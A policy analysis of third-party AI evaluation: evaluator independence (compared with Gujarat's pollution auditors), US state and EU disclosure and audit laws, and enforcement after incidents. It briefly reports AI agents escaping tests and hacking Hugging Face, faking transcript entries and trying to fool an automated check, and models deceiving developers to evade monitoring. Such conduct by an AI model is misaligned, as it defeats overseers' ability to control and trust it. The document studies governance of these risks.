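METR has admitted that its need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgement calls. It is much harder to say how much such a need changes an evaluator's findings, and the best measurement comes from pollution control in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The auditor visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. An auditor could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't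 taking all the measurements.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly put about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for two years. To learn the true pollution levels, they sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants in both groups.

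| | Usual practice | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Back-checks | None that auditors were told about | Unannounced repeats of 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year only |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

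Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't chosen them. So a shift to more honest firms under the new scheme can't explain the improvement.

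Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. The reductions came mostly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

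The trial can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Among plants under the new rules, reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, so that rule probably helped. The researchers also think the rules depended on each other. For example, if a plant can still choose its auditor, the auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks its work.

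### Ratings that the rated company pays for

In finance, bond issuers commonly pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay their debts. Strobl and Xia (2011), whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the companies could explain some of the gap.

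Griffin and Tang (2011) found that, within a single rating agency, the team that monitored ratings of complex debt products was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. The size of the disagreement between the teams predicted later downgrades. An AI evaluator might infer that the people who negotiate access shouldn't also write the conclusions.

### How much of this applies to AI?

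The closest match is an evaluator that the developer both chooses and pays, as Anthropic does with Faculty. The ratings study suggests that readers should ask about more than the evaluation fee. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, could want many other kinds of work from an AI company.

METR is a weaker match for Gujarat's auditors. It takes no fee, and it would risk its donors' support if it became known for leniency. Gujarat's auditors risked less by being lenient, because the regulator distrusted their reports and gave most only a token review. On the other hand, an auditor who lost one factory could look for work at hundreds of others. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so losing access to one would hurt METR much more.

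Nothing suggests that METR invents results. An evaluator that wants another invitation is probably more likely to accept a narrow question or soften a sentence than to falsify results, and outsiders would find that harder to detect than a false pollution reading. The law sets no limit for the risk of losing control of a model, and no college can send engineers into a developer unannounced to repeat the test.

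Accurate reports reduced pollution in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once as a penalty. Better evaluations of AI may not change much if developers face no comparable consequences.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine cases from high-risk industries. It describes auditors chosen by the company they audit as lenient because they want to be chosen again, and recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models. The paper doesn't measure how well each system worked, and it cites the Gujarat trial, so it adds little independent evidence that leniency occurs. It does suggest that governments have usually taken more control of auditing where the risks are severe and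 the information is sensitive, as they are in frontier AI.

### Do developers act on what evaluators find?

Developers gain credibility from outside scrutiny. Anthropic presents its embedded evaluators as a way to be publicly accountable for its decisions. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged in it to work with external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfil its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise.

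The public may also give developers more credit than evaluators intended, as when people mistook METR's early tests for audits. A company deserves some credit for giving evaluators access, but much more for fixing the problems they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of such fixes.

Stephen Casper, who led the 2024 paper on black-box audits, and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers judged that 211 of these were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer and might involve a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those, 179 met criteria for significant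 risk that the researchers had set in advance.

For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have documented the response publicly and attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the findings, or 86%. Governments did little better, with some documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

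The true share of serious findings that developers fixed could be much higher than 14%, because a company that quietly fixed a problem, or announced a fix without saying who had found it, would count as not having responded. Developers have some reason to say little about a fix, since a detailed announcement can help attackers and a lawyer may see it as an admission.

The Belfer Center study also doesn't show that cooperation works worse than confrontation, because its sample mixes reports from several kinds of organisation and its headline figures don't compare invited evaluators with uninvited ones. But it does support the worry about unearned credit. A developer can point to an outside evaluation as a sign of responsibility, and the public usually can't tell whether the evaluation changed anything.

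### The case for cooperation

These weaknesses matter more because a watchdog usually has no other quick way to get the same evidence. In the Hugging Face case, METR's team had the agents' transcripts within weeks of signing an agreement, whereas California's Attorney General alleges that subpoenas produced little beyond public material.

An evaluator on site can study how a company's safeguards work in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations so far have not reached developers' live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether the safeguards around those systems are good enough. Onsite evaluation is common in other fields, such as nuclear power. It can happen early enough to prevent harm, whereas a watchdog that works from public products must wait for their release.

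When evidence is too sensitive to publish, Anthropic shows it to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Without an evaluator's summary, the public may realistically get only the company's own.

Cooperative access has also produced unwelcome findings, including METR's warnings about rogue deployments and about the threshold that Anthropic's models might have crossed. Under the usual system in Gujarat, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the particulate limit. If METR were as compliant as those auditors, it probably would not have published its warnings.

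Developers can also refuse access. If evaluators regularly turned what they saw into lawsuits and news stories, the company would probably stop inviting them, and its competitors would notice. The public would then lose the evidence that only cooperation provides, and it might get nothing in return, since a watchdog can't publish documents it has never seen.

The Gujarat trial gives some support to this side as well. The reform removed the auditors' dependence on the plants but left most of the cooperation in place. Auditors under the new rules still arranged their visits with the plants in advance and gave advice on reducing pollution.

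### Effective altruism and the evaluators

Some critics also think evaluators are too alarmed about AI. Many of these complaints concern effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of its members consider advanced AI a threat to humanity's survival. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have singled out people at METR for close ties to both the movement and the companies they examine. Some White House officials and AI executives also see existing safety groups as too close to the leading developers.

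Some of the ties are personal. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

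The two accusations imply opposite errors. Someone who believes AI may destroy humanity might exaggerate a danger, while someone with friends at the company might play it down. Evaluators also have a commercial reason to exaggerate. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that frightening discoveries about new models attract attention in the press and on social media, which pushes evaluators towards dramatic tests.

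Some of METR's published conclusions, such as its view of the risk from Anthropic's July models, were reassuring, which doesn't fit a simple bias towards alarm. An evaluator's beliefs about AI are also a poor reason to dismiss a finding when other people can check the evidence. Those beliefs matter more when the developer has redacted the evidence and readers have to trust the evaluator's judgement.

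A marriage to a board member is a more conventional conflict of interest. Christiano's appointment came too late to affect the August report, if METR's account of the timing is right, but it bears on METR's later work at OpenAI. The usual remedy is for the person concerned to recuse themselves. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that evaluators have themselves proposed minimum conditions for independence, covering recusal, pay that depends on results, and access to models.

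Funding is harder to fix. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources supply much of the money for outside evaluations. An evaluator that refuses developers' money will depend more on those sources, which critics may also distrust. The contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems, but it works for paying clients, so relying on firms like it would bring back commercial ties. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. They would have the expertise, but also a strong incentive to make their rivals look bad.

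### Which aims can cooperation serve?

A watchdog should decide what it wants to prove before it signs anything.

| Aim | How well cooperation serves it |
|---|---|
| Warn the public about an unreleased model | Well, if the evaluator can publish its conclusions promptly |
| Test a developer's argument that its models are safe | Well, though readers may not see the evidence |
| Reconstruct an incident | Well for the models' behaviour; less well for the company's, which the terms may exclude |
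| Prove that a developer broke a law or a promise | Poorly, since the developer can keep the relevant records out of scope |
| Supply documents for a complaint, lawsuit or news story | Very poorly, because of confidentiality |
| Get a problem fixed | Often well in private, but the public may never be able to confirm the fix |

One organisation would struggle to act as both evaluator and watchdog for the same developer. Even if it put the work in separate teams and forbade them to share information, the developer could still end the evaluation team's access because of something the watchdog team published, and both teams would know it. If the organisation instead evaluated one company and acted as a watchdog over another, it would have to convince people that it wasn't going easy on the company that gave it access.

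Leicht makes a related proposal that the organizations running technical tests should not also campaign over who should have to commission them. Evaluation companies would become ordinary service providers, and governments or civil society groups with no stake in the business would direct their work. This would reduce the temptation to produce frightening results in support of a campaign, but a developer could still refuse to admit a tester hired by a hostile group.

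Separate organisations therefore seem the better choice, and they can make each other more useful. An evaluator that publishes the terms of its access and a list of what it couldn't check shows a watchdog where to look next. After the Hugging Face report, for example, a US senator pressed OpenAI about the limits on the investigation, and METR still agreed in November to do more work inside the company.

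## What must developers disclose by law?

Developers can refuse to give evaluators access, but laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require the largest developers to disclose some information. Watchdogs don't have to sign anything to read what developers publish, and they can quote it in complaints. However, most of what developers must disclose about unreleased models and safety incidents goes only to officials.

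### Who has to disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

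New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). But developers don't have to publish under the Illinois law until January 2028, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains.

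Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model normally counts as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. Developers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following its voluntary Code of Practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for developers' staff, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the companies that both California and EU rules cover.

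### What the public can read

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and a justification.

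A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their frameworks. A system card can serve as this report.

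Developers have to report on a model only if they release it to someone outside the company, and sharing it with an evaluator doesn't count as a release. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish a report on the unreleased model that powered most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The law also sets no minimum standard for the framework. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that a company could write that it considers these risks unimportant and so does essentially nothing about them. A company could also drop a promise just by publishing a new policy. The law's text does allow this, but a developer that drops a promise has to justify it in public, and anyone who kept the old version can compare the two. The 30-day allowance weakens this check, because a developer could apparently change a rule, release a model under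 the new one, and tell the public weeks later.

New York's wording is slightly stricter than California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires only a description of how they approach it. The New York office that administers the law can also add publication requirements by regulation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, requires developers to provide machine-readable risk summaries, which would make companies easier to compare.

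In Europe, the public is entitled to less information about safety. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Under the Code, a developer sends its full safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer has to publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

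All three states let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A watchdog can therefore tell roughly what is missing, and an investigator with legal powers may be able to get the full text later. But developers don't need approval to redact, and SB 53 doesn't give outsiders a way to challenge the decision.

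### What only officials can read

The confidential filings cover much of what a watchdog would most want to see. In all three states, large developers must, normally every three months, send officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, New York's to an office within the Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's to the state emergency management agency.

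The word "any" may leave a loophole. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company only has to report when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. SB 53 reduces this problem a little by requiring a company to describe in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, and to follow that framework. The company still decides how demanding that process is.

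Developers also have to tell officials about critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days from discovering the incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In all three states, the report only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

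These filings are exempt from public-records laws in all three states. California's legislature justified its exemption by finding that releasing the documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York's exemption covers internal-use reports filed under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to file them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court would probably read the exemption as lawmakers intended. The AI Act has no identical exemption, but it requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

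The states will publish some information about incidents in yearly reports, with companies' names removed. Because there are so few frontier developers, officials may also have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty, and who can seek it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Safety framework; report on each released model; yearly anonymised incident report from 2027 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use; original text of redacted documents, if they can obtain it | 15 days | $1 million per violation; Attorney General only |
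| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety framework; report on each released model; list of large developers; yearly anonymised incident report from 2028 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million; Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with publication duties from 2028 | Safety framework; report on each released model; redacted audit report; yearly anonymised incident report from 2029 | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million; Attorney General only |
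| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of training content; sometimes summaries of the safety framework and model reports | Full safety framework; full model reports; reports of serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; European Commission |

A watchdog can't sue under the three state laws for a missing or misleading disclosure. It can complain to the attorney general, or report an incident to the state through the same channel developers use. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

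The state fines are small. A large developer has at least $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that minimum. The penalty clauses in all three states also apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but the laws set no fine for failing to do so.

### Checking a release against a promise

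Under SB 53, the state can enforce the commitments in a company's published framework. To allege a violation, a watchdog needs to identify a commitment, show that the conditions for it applied, and show that the company didn't follow it. The watchdog doesn't need to show that a model is dangerous.

In February 2026, days after OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project alleged that the company had violated SB 53, California's new AI safety law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the allegation as a possible first test of the law. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, had said that the new model was the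 first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the required safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI accepted the classification but disputed the meaning of the clause. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card released with the model. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

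The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified its rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous.

If high cyber risk was enough to require the safeguards, OpenAI seems to have broken its framework. If the clause also required autonomy, the case depends on how good OpenAI's tests were, and an outsider would need the internal results to judge them. The timing counts somewhat against OpenAI, because a company that can explain what a rule means on the day it applies can easily excuse itself. But a clarification isn't necessarily a change of policy, and OpenAI published this one.

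Good faith might protect OpenAI against only part of the allegation. SB 53 forbids a large developer to break its own framework, and separately forbids it to make materially misleading statements about whether it has complied. The law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but has no similar exception for breaking the framework.

The California Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune whether it was investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local (2026). The office doesn't appear to have announced a decision on GPT-5.3-Codex, so it is still unclear how much ambiguity the law allows.

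SB 53 may encourage developers to write vague frameworks, which are harder to check. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make as it implements the law.

There is little systematic evidence on how well developers comply. At a hearing in August 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. In July, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, which assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, had warned that many companies were quietly walking back their safety commitments. That warning was about safety practices in general, not compliance with SB 53. Someone could score the published frameworks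 and system cards against the law's list of required subjects, but the score would not cover the confidential filings.

### An attack that OpenAI didn't have to report

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way. It has to be one of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
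- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons such as bioweapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. Under these definitions, a developer wouldn't have to report the theft of its most powerful model's weights if nobody had yet been hurt.

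The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured no one and cost far less than $1 billion, so it could qualify only as deception. Arnold and Llerena thought that month that the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, although public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The attack began during a test, but the definition excludes deception only in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exclusion arguably didn't apply. Goyal and colleagues overstate the exclusion when they describe the law as covering only behaviour outside an evaluation.

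Arnold and Llerena considered the remaining condition the hardest to meet. An incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills 50 people, even if it shows that AI agents can carry out a cyberattack by themselves. Arnold and Llerena concluded that it was far from clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

State officials were more definite. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August 10 hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't intended to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

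Snow testified 16 days before METR published its findings about faked transcript entries and agents trying to fool an automated check. Those findings make the evidence of deception considerably stronger than it was in July, though not conclusive. They are weaker evidence that the risk of a catastrophe had materially increased. In December, Bauer-Kahan's office still considered it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents had met the reporting threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

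The rule has a practical flaw whichever reading is right. The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies, and may need a long investigation to find out whether its model was being deceptive. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials need incident reports to help answer such questions, so it makes little sense to require the answers before anyone has to report.

Even if SB 53 had required OpenAI to report the incident, the public might have learned very little. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to work out what had happened, so its 15-day deadline for sending the state a short confidential report would have fallen in early August. OpenAI actually announced its models' involvement publicly on July 21 and later let in outside investigators. This voluntary disclosure was faster and much more informative than what SB 53 would have required.

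One argument for a narrow definition is that a small state office could struggle with hundreds of reports about minor escapes from test environments. Another is that engineers writing reports during an incident have less time to stop it. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

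But SB 53 was also meant to produce evidence about AI risks to inform future laws, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. Its reporting rule doesn't serve that purpose well if it misses incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which changed how many people thought about those risks. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

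### Proposals to widen the rules

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Newsom released recommendations on November 18 that included wider incident reporting, and that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

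The most specific proposal is Assembly Bill 1, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in December. It would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. That change alone might not have made the Hugging Face attack reportable, since nobody was hurt. But it would make deception by a model easier to report, because a developer would only have to see a materially increased risk of one death or serious injury. The bill would also require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like the one at OpenAI. The legislature can begin work on it in January.

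Arnold and Llerena would go further in some respects. They want developers to report signs of dangerous abilities and security failures before anyone is harmed, including those involving models that only the company's staff use. To limit the burden, a company could send a simple notice during an emergency and a full account afterwards. Regulators could demand further details, such as how the company detected the problem and whether there were earlier warnings.

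Under a wider definition, the state would receive more reports, but the public still couldn't read them unless lawmakers also changed the confidentiality rules. Arnold and Llerena favour protecting companies' secrets while letting governments release information where appropriate, both to the public and to companies that might be attacked in the same way. They note that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, helped analyse the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face had made some of the facts public.

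## When does the law oblige a developer to admit an auditor or researcher?

Disclosure laws rely on a developer to describe its own conduct. Someone else has to see the original records to check that description. Laws can provide for this access in several ways, and people tend to call all of them "audits".

A law can require a developer to hire an auditor, whom the developer normally chooses and pays. It can let a regulator inspect the developer, demand documents or the model itself, and bring in experts who answer to the regulator. Or it can give outsiders such as researchers and watchdogs a right to apply for access without an invitation from the company or the government. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor, and the EU has strong inspection powers. Neither gives outsiders a general right of access to AI developers. The closest equivalent is a European rule written for online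 platforms and search engines.

### Illinois's hired auditors

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, each developer must retain an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk. The audit doesn't have to cover incident reports or the treatment of whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

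The developer chooses the auditor. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier AI safety, so a large accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although nobody has yet settled what those are for frontier AI.

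These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. But the Act doesn't require developers to change auditors after a few years, or require anyone to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. It also doesn't specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest. An auditor that wants next year's work would therefore face some of the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat.

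The auditor has a legal right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Evaluators such as METR have had to negotiate for records like these. The developer can require auditors to read the material on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't mention running the model or interviewing staff, so an auditor who wants to do either might have to argue that it is necessary.

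The auditor's report must describe any material deviation from the developer's framework, such as releasing a model before finishing a required test, and explain the reasons for it. It must also assess the company's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, and disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. After receiving the report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state.

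Officials who ask for the report also get a redacted copy. The Attorney General may be able to obtain the full text through an investigation, but the audit clause doesn't grant access to it. If the full report or the auditor's notes reach the state, they are exempt from public records requests.

Even a redacted report could be very useful to a watchdog, which could attach it to a complaint as a signed account of the company's conduct by someone who had seen the originals. There is also a practical case for letting developers hire the auditors, because Illinois's emergency management agency is unlikely to have staff who could audit a frontier developer.

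### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can begin by using the European Union's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) to request the documentation that the AI Act requires developers to draw up, and any other information needed to assess compliance.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model if those documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must provide access or face a fine.

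*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can use, and more if the evaluation needs it. That can include the weights, the source code and the ability to change the system's state while it is running.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. A developer that can watch a test may work out what the testers suspect and prepare its answers. Few evaluators who rely on a developer's voluntary cooperation could insist on this privacy.

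The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can find them through an open call, choose members of its scientific panel or use public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the past 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission can dismiss the expert in response only if the evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" shows that they don't qualify.

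These rules solve much of the problem of developers choosing their own examiners, but they may leave fewer eligible examiners. METR's access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI could count against it, even though they are unpaid. Few groups have experience with unreleased frontier models, and most of those that do gained it through such agreements.

Appointed experts work for the Commission and must keep confidential information secret, so a watchdog can't use the appointment to gather material for a campaign. A watchdog also has little say over whether an inspection happens. The regulation mentions formal complaints from companies that build products on another developer's model, and the Commission must hear such a company before closing a case that began with its complaint. The regulation gives no similar right to a nonprofit that has noticed something suspicious.

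### The scientific panel and the first requests

Independent scientists have more influence over what the AI Office looks into. The Commission appointed a scientific panel on June 1, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It can have up to 60 members, most of whom work in academia. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*, members can't work for a developer or have a contract with one, and their declarations of interest are public.

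If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, it can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, which then has two weeks to decide whether to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Because the panel's members have signed confidentiality declarations, they are better placed to warn officials than to warn the public.

According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on October 9, 2026, to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models. No alert appears to have been made public.

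As far as is publicly known, the Commission has used only the mildest of its powers in response to those incidents, the request for information. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. In December a spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation. According to Bloomberg's sources, formal proceedings could open in December or January.

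The case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and legal experts have questioned whether the law covers them. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the companies successfully argue that the exemption applies, the Commission could find it very hard to inspect models that only their own staff use, which are the models outsiders know least about.

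### Evaluators under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring developers to admit outside evaluators, but it is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers can show they comply with the AI Act in other ways.

Developers that sign must have qualified, independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer is exempt if its model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if it can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts.

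Both exceptions make some sense. A minor update to a well-tested model may not need a full outside assessment, and there are few qualified evaluators to hire. But the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is similar enough and whether it searched hard enough for an evaluator. A company that started looking late, or offered unattractive terms, might find nobody and claim the exception.

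The Code lists activations, gradients and the model version with the fewest safeguards as examples of what evaluators might need. The AI Office was still working out what should count as independence in June 2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence external evaluators should have.

A watchdog might benefit more from what the Code requires after a model's release. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access for continued monitoring. Developers must publish the criteria for judging applications, but they still decide which applicants to accept. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish their findings, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

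### Can researchers use Europe's platform law?

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets a national regulator, rather than the company, decide whether a researcher gets internal data from a very large online platform. The researcher applies to the regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that the data will be secure, and promise to publish the results free of charge. If the researcher meets these conditions, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data.

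The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example because the data would reveal trade secrets. If it does, it must suggest another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. Detailed rules for these applications took effect in October 2025.

A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is publicly accessible on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Researchers at nonprofits can use this provision even if they don't belong to a research organisation. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

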